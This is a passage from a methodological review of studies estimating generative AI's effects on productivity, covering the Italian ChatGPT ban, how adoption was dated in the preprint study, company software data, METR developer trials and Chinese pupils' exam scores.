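Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, also studied what happened when ChatGPT returned to Italy. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and measured productivity by counting new projects, code changes and requests to merge code. Italian users' productivity fell 6.4 percent during the ban, relative to the other two countries, and returned to within 1 percent of its earlier level afterwards.

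Four-week averages of the weekly estimates show why the recovery matters. A value of 1 represents Italy's relative productivity in the last week before the ban.

| Four weeks starting | Estimate | If the earlier drift had continued |
|---|---|---|
| February 4 | 1.04 | |
| March 4 | 0.99 | |
| April 1 (ban) | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| April 29 (access restored) | 1.01 | 0.89 |

Italian productivity was already declining before the ban, and the same trend would have brought it about as low in April as it actually went. The usual check for pre-trends did not detect this decline because none of the weekly estimates before the ban differed significantly from 1. If the data had ended on April 28, no one could have distinguished the ban's effect from the earlier trend. The recovery makes it possible to distinguish them, because a steady decline would have continued. Something else temporary could still have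 caused the dip, but it would have had to begin and end at about the same time as the ban.

Bonabi and colleagues' other results fit the dates of the ban less well. Knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, didn't change significantly during the ban but was 9.6 percent above its earlier level afterwards. They count this as a benefit of ChatGPT, but if access increases knowledge sharing, losing access should have reduced it. Among the newest quarter of users, productivity fell by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned.

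That fall among novices is the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that a window of a few days is too short, but they get similar results from the first week of the ban alone, so the length of the window can't be the whole explanation. The studies also use different comparison countries, definitions of a novice and measures of output. One measures whether a user did anything that day, and the other measures how much they did.

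### One country and many ways around the block

Both programmer studies calculate standard errors as if users were independent of one another. But a strike or a holiday affects Italians all at once, so the true margins of error are probably wider. In Bonabi and colleagues' estimates, Italy's relative productivity moved by as much as 5.3 points from one week to the next before the ban, and fell by 7.9 points in the ban's first week. Under Rambachan and Roth's method, that fall is compatible with no effect if other influences could have moved productivity 1.5 times as much as the largest weekly change before the ban (an M of 1.5), even before allowing for sampling error.

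Most of the remaining fall came in the last week of the ban, which included the April 25 holiday that Italy shares with Portugal but not with France. The regression adjusts for the number of working days, but the holiday fell on a Tuesday, and many Italians may have also taken the Monday off.

Workarounds also make the comparison less clear. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale on the first working day of the ban. Over that week, about 9 percent more people than expected used hard-to-detect entry points to the anonymity network Tor. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, also remained available. The estimates therefore measure the effect of making ChatGPT harder to reach, which is probably smaller than the effect of removing it. People seem to get around geographic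 blocks elsewhere too. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, detected more ChatGPT use in scientific preprints from countries where it was restricted than in those from other countries.

### An 8.7 percent loss on the stock market

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues studied investors rather than programmers. During the ban, Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed on the stock market by about 8.7 percent, according to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*.

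Four weeks of lost productivity can't plausibly explain a loss that large. If a company is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing a month's profit would lower its value by only about 0.6 percent (1/180). Investors may have feared a lasting ban or stricter regulation across Europe, or something else may have hit the same companies that month. The figure is therefore a poor measure of what ChatGPT contributed to output in April 2023.

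Bertomeu and colleagues make a closer comparison in their working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. They find that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same Italian company, so bad news about the company can't easily explain the difference. The gap between buying and selling prices for shares also widened, especially for companies that few analysts followed. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, adds that software for detecting AI-written text found less AI use among the analysts in Italy during the ban.

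Other studies, including *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025), have used the same four weeks to examine other outcomes. Kreitmeir and Raschky correct for the number of outcomes in their own study, but no correction covers all the studies of this event, so some of the significant results across these studies may be due to chance.

In Savat (2023), *A cautionary tale*, Bertomeu says the ban shows what can go wrong when regulators act without cost-benefit analysis or public input. The study suggests that a sudden block has costs, but it doesn't measure any benefit to privacy, so it can't show that the costs were too high.

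Losing a tool for a month also doesn't show what having it for years would do. When a programmer who relies on ChatGPT loses access, her output may fall by more in the first week than ChatGPT had raised it, because she has to go back to old habits. She may also put off a difficult task until the chatbot returns, so the ban only delays that work. A company deciding in April 2023 whether to hire a junior programmer would hardly have changed its plans over a block that might end within weeks.

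## Scientists' preprint output and the dating of AI adoption

A regulator set the date on which everyone in Italy lost ChatGPT. Studies of individual users rarely have such a date, so they must work out when each person started using AI. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) inferred it from scientists' own papers. It reports that researchers posted 36 percent more preprints (papers shared online before peer review) on arXiv, the main archive for physics, mathematics and computer science, after they began writing with a language model. The increase was 53 percent on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 60 percent on SSRN, which covers social science and law. However, this way of dating adoption produces a large increase even if AI has no effect.

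### From a flagged abstract to an adoption date

The study covers January 2022 to June 2024 and includes authors who had posted at least four preprints from 2018 to 2021. It leaves out core AI research, which was growing quickly anyway. To detect AI-assisted writing, Kusumegi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. Their detector uses these frequencies to estimate the share of an abstract that AI has modified. It flags an abstract posted after December 2022 if the estimate exceeds 0.1.

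The estimate then takes four steps, which the study's supplement sets out.

1. An author's adoption month is the first month in which they posted a flagged abstract. The study counts them as an AI user from then on.
2. Authors with no flagged abstracts form the comparison group. Each gets a made-up adoption month, drawn at random from January 2023 to June 2024.
3. For each of those 18 months, the researchers combine the authors who adopted in that month with the comparison authors assigned to it. They then stack the 18 data sets into one.
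4. An event study compares adopters' output with the comparison group's, using the month just before adoption as the reference period.

Stacking avoids the "forbidden comparisons" that can distort studies of staggered adoption, because no adopter ever serves as a control. The event study uses a Poisson regression, which suits small counts and can handle months with no papers. Its coefficients are in log points, and the 36 percent figure seems to be a coefficient of 0.362 read directly as a percentage. If so, the actual increase is 44 percent.

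Kusumegi and colleagues exclude the month of adoption from their overall estimate because they can only date adoption to a month when an author posts a paper, which makes output in that month high by definition. They also warn that adoption dates may depend on productivity and that a causal interpretation requires assumptions that are hard to satisfy. Even so, they write in the opening of the published article that using language models "accelerates manuscript output".

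### How an increase appears without any effect

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that leaving out the adoption month isn't enough, because the month before it is distorted too.

Suppose that AI has no effect on an author's output, which varies at random around a constant average. The detector flags each of her papers with probability p. If she posts n papers in a month, the chance that it flags at least one is

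q(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each paper has a 20 percent chance of being flagged, the chance that a month contains a flagged paper is 20 percent with one paper and 49 percent with three. The month of a scientist's first flagged paper, which counts as her adoption month, is therefore likely to be productive. The month before it can't contain a flagged paper, or her adoption would have been dated earlier, so it is likely to be unproductive. Months after adoption can contain any number of flagged papers, so they are ordinary. The regression compares these ordinary months with an unusually unproductive one and finds an increase.

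The size of this false effect is easy to calculate if output follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a constant average rate. If the author posts μ papers a month on average, her flagged and unflagged papers are two independent Poisson counts, with averages of pμ and (1 − p)μ. A month without flagged papers therefore still has (1 − p)μ unflagged ones on average. After adoption, the average is the full μ. The coefficient is the logarithm of the ratio:

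log(μ / [(1 − p)μ]) = −log(1 − p)

With p = 0.2, this gives 0.22, an apparent increase of 25 percent (1/0.8 = 1.25). The author's usual output cancels out, so the false effect is the same for prolific and occasional authors. A detector that flagged 30 percent of papers would produce a coefficient of about 0.36, the study's result for arXiv, even if AI had no effect on output.

The author posts at least one flagged paper in the adoption month, so the average number of flagged papers that month is pμ/(1 − e^(−pμ)), plus the usual (1 − p)μ unflagged ones. The table shows the results for p = 0.2 and μ = 0.2 papers a month, which is close to the 2022 average for the arXiv sample.

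| Month | Expected number of papers |
|---|---|
| Just before adoption | 0.16 |
| Adoption month | 1.18 |
| Any later month | 0.20 |

Renault and colleagues reran the original code and put the missing adoption month back into the graph, which then showed a sharp spike of this kind.

In this model, a check for pre-trends would show no problem. The comparison authors never posted a flagged paper, so from January 2023 their output also averages (1 − p)μ. Both groups go through the same selection until adoption, so their output moves in parallel. It diverges afterwards because only adopters' months can then include flagged papers.

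### Simulations and placebo tests

Renault and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100,000 authors over 30 months, in which AI had no effect. When they dated each author's adoption of AI from their first flagged paper, the usual test at the 5 percent level showed a significant positive effect in 99.8 percent of simulations. When they assigned adoption dates at random, it did so in 4.9 percent, about the rate expected by chance.

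They then rebuilt the arXiv part of the study from public records and replaced the AI detector with rules that can't detect AI use.

| Sign of "adoption" | Average coefficient afterwards |
|---|---|
| AI detector, as in the original study | 0.36 |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in an abstract | 0.37 |
| Random flags | 0.30 |
| AI detector, applied before ChatGPT existed | 0.11 |

Under this method, scientists appear to become more productive after they first use the word "data" in an abstract. The figure for random flags summarizes three versions, which flagged 10, 20 and 30 percent of papers and gave coefficients of 0.16, 0.31 and 0.44. These are larger than the 0.11, 0.22 and 0.36 that the Poisson formula predicts. One likely reason is that real output is more clustered than a Poisson process. Someone may post three papers in one month and none for the next six, which makes flag-free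 months even less productive than the formula assumes.

The 0.25 left after subtracting the 0.11 from the 0.36 is not a reliable estimate of AI's effect, because the false effect grows with the share of papers flagged, and the detector flagged fewer papers before ChatGPT existed.

PNAS published a revised version of the comment in August under the original study's title, *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026). It adds a test that reverses the detector, so that authors count as adopting AI when they first post an abstract that looks human-written. Their output also appears to rise after that point. The increase is larger than under the original rule because more than half of the abstracts look human-written.

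### Why the original checks missed it

Kusumegi and colleagues ran many checks, including some with other AI detectors and one that counted only lead authors as adopters. They found an increase each time, but they always dated adoption by the first flagged paper. Even with a perfect detector, the false effect would be −log(1 − p), where p would then be the true share of AI-assisted papers.

Newer estimators for staggered adoption don't solve this problem either, because they assume the adoption dates are correct. Renault and colleagues got similar results with several of these estimators.

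The original study's results at different detection thresholds fit both explanations. On arXiv, the coefficient falls from 0.371 at a threshold of 0.05 to 0.201 at a threshold of 0.5. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that a strict threshold misses early AI use and so puts some AI users in the comparison group. Renault and colleagues point out that a strict threshold flags fewer papers, which shrinks the false effect.

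In another check, Kusumegi and colleagues raised the threshold and excluded authors whose borderline papers made their adoption date unclear. The arXiv coefficient stayed between 0.35 and 0.38, which fits the original explanation, but a false effect would also have stayed about the same. Under this rule, the months before adoption still can't contain any papers above the original threshold of 0.1, whether borderline or clearly AI-assisted.

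The differences between groups of authors have the same problem. On arXiv, the estimated gain is 43 percent for authors with East Asian names and 26 percent for those with Caucasian names. Kusumegi and colleagues take this as a sign that AI helps most when people write in a second language. That may be true, but such people probably also use AI for more of their abstracts, which would make the false effect larger for them. Under the Poisson formula, flag rates of 35 and 23 percent alone would produce both figures.

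### How much of the increase could be real

Renault and colleagues show that this design would find an increase whether or not AI affected scientists' output, so the 36 percent increase is not evidence of an effect. They do not claim that AI has no effect, and they don't estimate how much of the increase is false. Calling the result an association instead of a causal effect doesn't solve the problem, because the pattern would appear even if authors' output had not changed.

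They did not systematically examine the study's other findings, such as the result that complex writing is no longer a sign of a good paper when AI helped write it. Kusumegi and colleagues had apparently not published a reply by early December 2026.

Surveys provide some separate evidence of a real effect. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Google, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly 7 hours a week with AI and spending most of that time on more research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, that would mean doing about 18 percent more work in the same time (45/38 = 1.18). But the scientists may have overestimated their time savings, and the chatbots of 2023 and early 2024 were much weaker than the tools available by 2026, so an increase of 36 percent or more in that earlier period would be surprising.

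### Did the outcome set the date?

Researchers can make the same mistake whenever they infer adoption from what people produce. They can check for it by asking whether they could have recorded the adoption date if the person had produced nothing at that time. The date on which a university bought licenses passes this test. So does a date that users report themselves, although they may misremember it. The date of the first AI-assisted change to a program's code fails if the outcome is the number of code changes, and can also fail if the outcome rises and falls with that number, as bugs or hours worked might.

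A placebo test can show how much a wrong adoption date matters. The researcher keeps the dating rule but flags preprints at random, about as often as the AI detector did.

One analysis by Kusumegi and colleagues passes the test because it relies on a product launch whose date no reader's behavior determined. Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to Bing in February 2023, and the researchers compared people who reached arXiv through Bing with people who came through Google. After the launch, Bing users opened books 26 percent more often relative to Google users. The two groups may differ in other ways.

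### A break in the calendar

In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (2026), Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London, also avoids relying on inferred adoption dates. He counts monthly submissions without trying to detect AI, looks for changes in the growth rate, and only then compares the timing of any changes with the release of AI models.

The number of papers outside computer science grew by 8.1 percent a year from January 2022 to November 2025. Contaldi concludes that chatbots had no detectable effect on output in these fields, since the whole archive had grown by about 9 percent a year before ChatGPT. But the 9 percent includes computer science, and his data for separate fields start only in 2022. If the other fields grew more slowly than the whole archive before ChatGPT, 8.1 percent could be an acceleration, so his result doesn't rule out a moderate effect of the early chatbots.

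The change in 2026 is much clearer. From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions outside computer science were 17 percent above their earlier trend, and those in mathematics were 27 percent above. Mathematicians posted 3,945 papers in September 2025 and 8,203 a year later. The increase began a few months after AI companies released models that can work on long tasks on their own.

About two-thirds of the growth in mathematics came from more authors, and only 18 percent from more papers per author. A study that follows established authors, as Kusumegi and colleagues' does, could therefore miss much of this growth even if it dated their adoption of AI perfectly.

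Using one adoption date for everyone would make anything else that changed in early 2026 look like an effect of AI. Contaldi's best answer to this problem is the pattern across fields. Output growth in theoretical particle physics rose from 4 percent in 2025 to 22 percent in 2026, while growth in experimental particle physics, where papers depend on large machines, fell from 14 to 11 percent. However, both fields were about 15 percent above their own earlier trends, although the experimental figure is much less precise.

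Computer science is also a poor comparison group because computer scientists had access to the same AI models. Its submissions were 5.5 percent above trend, which leaves a difference of 11.6 percentage points. If the models also raised computer scientists' output, that difference understates the effect in other fields.

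## Customer support and software development in company data

A company that gives its staff an AI tool usually knows who received it and when. Researchers with its records don't have to infer adoption from what people produce, an inference that created a false gain in the preprint study. They can also count solved customer problems or changes to a program directly, instead of looking for effects in wages or employment. The gains in these counts are often large, but not all of them appear in finished products.

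### A support assistant that arrived in stages

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company, which introduced an AI assistant to different agents on different dates. According to Alex Imas's running review of the research, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, agents resolved 14 to 15 percent more issues per hour with the assistant. Less experienced agents gained 30 to 35 percent. The most skilled gained very little, and the quality of their work sometimes fell slightly.

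Agents who are still waiting for the assistant can serve as the comparison group. This is more credible than a comparison based on voluntary uptake, because the company sets the date each agent gets access, regardless of the agent's own plans. Managers' plans might still affect that date, for example if they start with the teams they expect to do best.

Estimates for new recruits need particular care because recruits improve quickly even without AI. Suppose a recruit resolves 2.0 issues an hour in her first month and 2.4 in her fourth. If recruits got the assistant first and were compared with veterans whose output was steady, ordinary learning would look like a 20 percent gain from AI. The large effect for novices is therefore convincing only if the study compares them with agents who have been in the job equally long.

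One reason weaker agents gain more may be that they follow the AI's suggestions more often. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, the lowest-rated fifth of agents followed the suggestions 39 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the highest-rated fifth.

The assistant in the rollout study was an early tool that advised a person handling the conversation, so the 15 percent gain is poor evidence about later systems that deal with customers on their own.

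### A firm that ordered twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

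The tools, the order or both could have caused this. Everyone received the order on the same date, but developers began using AI at different times, which the company's usage logs record. A regression can therefore separate the change after June 2025 from the change when each developer uses AI. The result depends heavily on how the regression is specified.

| Specification | Gain in pull requests from AI use |
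|---|---|
| One step at adoption, one shift after the order | 42% |
| One step at adoption, a constant for every month | 22% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna's method | 18%, not significant |
| Comparison with predictions from developers not yet using AI | 14%, borderline |
| Step at adoption plus growth with accumulated use, a constant for every month | 46% by April 2026 |

In the first row, the shift after the order is only 10 percent. He and colleagues prefer the last row, in which output jumps by about 12 percent at adoption and then rises as a developer accumulates AI-written code. They acknowledge that this later rise is an association, since people who produce more also accumulate more AI-written code.

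They conclude that AI multiplied the company's output of pull requests by about 1.5 to 2.09, depending on how much of the increase shared by all developers was due to AI. The lower figure isn't a firm minimum, because most of it comes from the accumulated-use term. The methods in the third and fourth rows would give a figure below 1.2, although they can miss a benefit that reached all developers at once.

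The small shift in June 2025 doesn't rule out a large effect of the order, because pressure from a twelve-month target may build as the deadline approaches. Much of the increase came in early 2026, for everyone at once. Better AI models and automated code reviewers also reached the whole company during the study, and the monthly constants combine all of these influences. Only 36 developers worked without AI after the last model release in the study, which left few people to compare AI users with.

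The order also prompted many developers to adopt AI. A developer who took it seriously might have started using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and changed her working habits in the same month. The regression estimate for the tool would then include the effects of both changes. Separating these effects would require data from similar companies that introduced the same tools without a target.

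Another weakness is that the main regressions count a developer as an AI user only in months with recorded use. Someone on leave for three weeks submits fewer pull requests and is also less likely to open a coding tool, so months with little work tend to count as months without AI. An event study that starts from each developer's first use is less exposed to this problem and gives gains of 32 percent after three months, 27 percent after six and 41 percent after nine.

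The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which is decent evidence that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. However, AI tends to write longer code, so a longer pull request doesn't necessarily accomplish more. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

Much of the burden fell on reviewers. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but this measure misses many defects and doesn't show how hard the code will be to maintain.

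### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used GitHub activity and Microsoft's usage data for more than 100,000 developers to track AI's effect through the stages of software production. They distinguish three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which edit code under the developer's supervision; and autonomous agents, which take a task and return a finished pull request. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. (A commit is a saved set of changes.)

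| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none possible | about +30% |

The widely quoted 180 percent increase in commits is a sum of estimates for different groups of developers. The autocomplete estimate comes from developers who subscribed to GitHub Copilot in 2022, and the agent estimates come from developers who adopted agents in 2025.

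The percentages also give every developer equal weight. With interactive agents, commits rose 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 a week, and 62 percent among the most active quarter, who had averaged 20.7. Weighting the four groups by their earlier activity gives a rise of about 70 percent in total commits, well below the 109 percent in the table.

Demirer and colleagues match each adopter with a developer who was similarly active exactly one year earlier. They do this because developers who appear not to use AI now may be using it privately, which would make the effect look too small. But anything else that made developers busier in 2025 than in 2024 then counts as an effect of AI.

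People also tend to adopt tools when they start a burst of work. To gauge the resulting bias, Demirer and colleagues ran placebo tests on two products without AI. Adopters of GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, showed no lasting gain. Commits by adopters of Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines, stayed about 23 percent higher. Bias of that size would explain less than half of the estimated effect on commits.

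The effect on releases is less consistent. Releases rose 29 percent among adopters of Claude Code but hardly at all among adopters of OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's interactive agent. The estimate also excludes most developers, because they had published no release in the eleven weeks before adoption, so it misses cases where AI helped someone finish a first program.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to bottlenecks, because people still have to review code, combine it and decide what to publish. In their model, if AI multiplies the code reaching a stage by A while human work at that stage stays the same, the stage's output is multiplied by

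[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly output at that stage responds to the amount of incoming code, and σ measures how easily code can substitute for human work. They estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and even an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26 percent.

They chose σ to fit the shrinking effects, so the model illustrates the bottleneck explanation but doesn't independently test it. Longer code could also account for part of the shrinkage, by inflating the first row of the table. A release can also contain more features than before, in which case the last row understates the gain.

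Demirer and colleagues then looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, although the increase was small in some marketplaces. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any of the four. These are trends over time without a comparison group, and they don't cover software that companies write for themselves. The new apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. People also have limited time for apps, so a better app may take users from another one.

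### Dating adoption by a settings file

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* compares 806 open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. In the first month, adopters added several times as much code as expected, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automated code checker rose by 30 percent and stayed high. The code's complexity, a measure of how hard it is to understand, also rose and stayed high. The increase is 42 percent in the paper's main results but 25 percent in its discussion section.

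The study dates a project's adoption of Cursor from the first commit of a Cursor settings file in its public history. That commit counts as activity, so every adopting project is active in the month it adopts, whereas a comparison project can be idle. The person who adds the file may also be about to start a lot of work. Such bursts can be large. In Demirer and colleagues' Docker placebo, which dates adoption from a similar file, developers' commits were 413 percent above normal in the first week.

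The distortion is probably smaller than in the preprint study, because the months before adoption can contain any number of ordinary commits. But it still makes the first month's jump a poor measure of Cursor's effect.

A burst of work also affects the findings on quality, because warnings and complexity are totals for the whole program. A month of intense coding can permanently raise both, whoever wrote the code. In a further analysis that accounts for changes in the program's size, Cursor raises complexity by about 9 percent and has no significant effect on warnings. That 9 percent is better evidence than the unadjusted estimate that AI made the code itself more complicated.

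The absence of a lasting gain in speed is also hard to interpret, because the settings file shows only that somebody tried Cursor, and the team may have stopped using it a month later. Speed did stay higher in months when developers were still changing the file, but people were also working on the project in those months, which could by itself explain the higher speed.

### Developers who were slower with AI

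In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

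Cui and colleagues ran three trials of an earlier AI coding assistant with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. Access to the assistant raised completed pull requests by 26 percent.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new ones took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more) (METR 2026). METR considers these estimates unreliable because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants also said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

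Randomization can't correct for tasks that never enter the trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. Her true saving is 20 percent, but if she leaves those four tasks out of the trial, it will find no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the gain. It also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made this selection worse.

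In spring 2026, METR (2026) instead surveyed 349 technical workers. Their median estimate was that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. These figures are weak evidence of the size of the gain, because the developers in the first trial badly misjudged AI's effect on their own work. METR's own staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest estimates.

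### Why the designs disagree

The results differ partly because people were working on different kinds of code. At the company with the doubling target, adopting AI raised pull requests by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones. METR's first trial used only mature projects. Its developers also had to choose each task before learning whether they could use AI, while employees with free access to AI can choose the work it does best.

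Selection makes AI tools look better than they are in company and GitHub data, because enthusiasts adopt them early and use them most when they are busy. METR's second trial had the opposite bias because enthusiasts stayed away.

The tools also changed quickly. Cui and colleagues tested autocomplete, METR's first trial used the tools of early 2025, and the data from He and colleagues run to April 2026. Demirer and colleagues find that the gain among early adopters of Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. But He and colleagues find no extra gain for AI users after that release.

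The two results can both be right because the comparison groups differ. Demirer et al. compare adopters with developers from a year earlier, so their estimate includes the benefit of a better model and anything else new in late 2025. He et al. compare AI users with their coworkers in the same month, so their estimate excludes any benefit that also reached those coworkers, for example through automated review.

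Studies of the same generation of tools can disagree even when they measure the same outcomes. Demirer and colleagues present the trials by Cui and colleagues as support for their autocomplete estimates. Both found sizeable gains, but they agree less closely than the headline figures suggest. The trials found a 14 percent rise in commits and a 26 percent rise in pull requests, while Demirer and colleagues' GitHub comparison found rises of 36 and 11 percent, respectively. Chance and differences between the developers may explain the gap.

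Time per task and output per week can both rise. Suppose a task takes a developer 2 hours by hand and 2.4 hours with an AI agent, but she can supervise two agents at once. Each task takes 20 percent longer, yet in a 40-hour week she finishes about 33 tasks instead of 20. METR found that developers who worked this way had trouble reporting how long each task took.

### Time saved and value gained

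Neither hours nor pull requests measure the value of the work. In the METR paper *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) distinguish the gain on tasks people did before AI, the gain on tasks they do with it, and the gain in value.

For example, a developer used to build four features in a 40-hour week. With AI, she builds them in 20 hours and spends the other 20 on charts and dashboards that would have taken 100 hours by hand. She is twice as productive on her old tasks. Everything she now produces in a week would have taken 140 hours by hand, so by that measure she is 3.5 times as productive. But she didn't build the dashboards before because they weren't worth 100 hours of her time. In Cunningham and Whitfill's model, the gain in value lies between these two figures and can be far below the gain on new tasks.

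Some figures about AI companies are similar to the 3.5 in this example. Epoch AI, a research group, asked AI models how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write the changes to OpenAI's Codex by hand. On a small but growing share of days, the estimate for one contributor's work was more than 24 hours. Much of that code might not exist if someone had had to write it by hand.

At Anthropic, contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies researchers' effective output at least doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as before. That condition is far from certain, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. But the calculation shows that a measure of activity can far exceed even an optimistic estimate of useful output.

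### Why company and national figures move less

A productivity gain on some tasks is smaller when averaged over all tasks. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) discusses an estimate in which people regularly use Claude for tasks that account for 11 percent of wages, and Claude cuts the time those tasks take by 80 percent. A standard formula puts the gain in total output at 0.11 × ln(5), or about 18 percent.

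That formula assumes that the economy can shift fairly easily toward the tasks that now take less time. If the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, AI saves 80 percent of 11 percent, or 8.8 percent, of all working time, and output rises by under 10 percent. METR suspects that even the original estimate of how much AI helps is too high.

Developers can also produce more code and pull requests without increasing their company's revenue. This happens when two competitors both use AI to add features and neither gains customers or raises prices. Customers may still benefit, but revenue per worker won't reflect that benefit. Companies may also spend heavily on training and reorganization before they see any return.

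The evidence on whole companies fits a modest average effect so far. In research that Imas summarizes, Aldasoro and colleagues use data on more than 12,000 European firms from 2019 to 2024 and estimate that AI raised labor productivity by 4 percent at the firms that adopted it. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70 percent of their firms used AI, but over 80 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three years. Executives may not notice an effect of 1 or 2 percent, so their answers don't rule one out.

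National statistics have begun to look more favorable. American labor productivity grew by 2.8 percent in the latest year of data that Imas reports, compared with an average of 2.2 percent over six years. The economist Jason Furman, previously a skeptic, now thinks AI may be contributing. But a national growth rate has no comparison group. Much of the six-year period also came before ChatGPT, so something other than AI must explain a good part of the strong growth.

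## Exam scores of Chinese secondary-school pupils

Employers mostly care whether the work gets done, but teachers set homework so that pupils learn by doing it. A chatbot can therefore raise a pupil's homework marks while she learns less. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, measured both outcomes for 26,811 pupils in one county in central China. They estimate that AI had raised pupils' homework scores by 18 percent and lowered their closed-book exam scores by 20 percent six to ten months after they first used it. The direction of these effects is plausible, but there are several reasons to doubt their size.

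### Better homework, worse exams

The pupils were in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools and made up about 90 percent of the county's secondary enrollment. The data run from September 2022 to June 2025, or 30 months excluding summer breaks. Teachers write and grade the monthly exams, which cover seven subjects in the lower grades and nine in the upper ones. Homework times come from an online platform that records when a pupil opens and submits each assignment.

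The data on AI use come from a retrospective survey. In late June 2025, the local education bureau asked pupils through their class chat groups when they had first used generative AI, and teachers told them to look up the registration date in the app. About 80 percent had used it, mostly through Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, and uptake had accelerated in September 2024 and January 2025.

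Strömberg and colleagues use Callaway and Sant'Anna's method for staggered adoption. For pupils who started in month g, the effect in a later month t is

E[Yₜ − Y₍g−1₎ | started in g] − E[Yₜ − Y₍g−1₎ | never started]

For pupils who started using AI in October 2024, for example, the method takes the change in their average score between September 2024 and April 2025. It subtracts the change over the same months among the one-fifth of pupils who had not used AI by June 2025. Scores are on a scale where 100 is the average for pupils not using AI.

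Average homework time fell from 64 minutes per assignment to about 45. Exam scores fell for about six months after first use and then leveled off at 20 percent below the comparison group, a loss of 1.4 standard deviations (SD). Before first use, users scored within about 0.2 percent of the comparison group, with no visible pre-trend.

The bureau supplied results only from each pupil's current school, so pupils in grades 7 and 10 have just one year of data. Pupils who started using AI before entering that school have no scores from before they used it, so they can't contribute to the estimate. Only the 8,466 pupils in grades 9 and 12 have data for all 30 months, so all the study's findings about 2022 and early 2023 come from them.

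After more than five months of use, 81 percent of AI users finished their homework in under 50 minutes, faster than almost any non-user. Users who took 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took as long. According to the newsletter buildcognitiveresonance, a Google researcher concluded that AI users do as well as others or better "if you control for how long students spend studying". The newsletter objects that this control removes the main finding. The objection is right, because AI may do harm by reducing the time pupils spend on homework.

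The comparison doesn't show that AI is harmless to pupils who keep working, either. Pupils chose how long to spend on homework, and those who kept it up may differ from the others in motivation or parental supervision. Strömberg and colleagues also caution against treating the comparison as causal.

### Two very different figures for entrance exams

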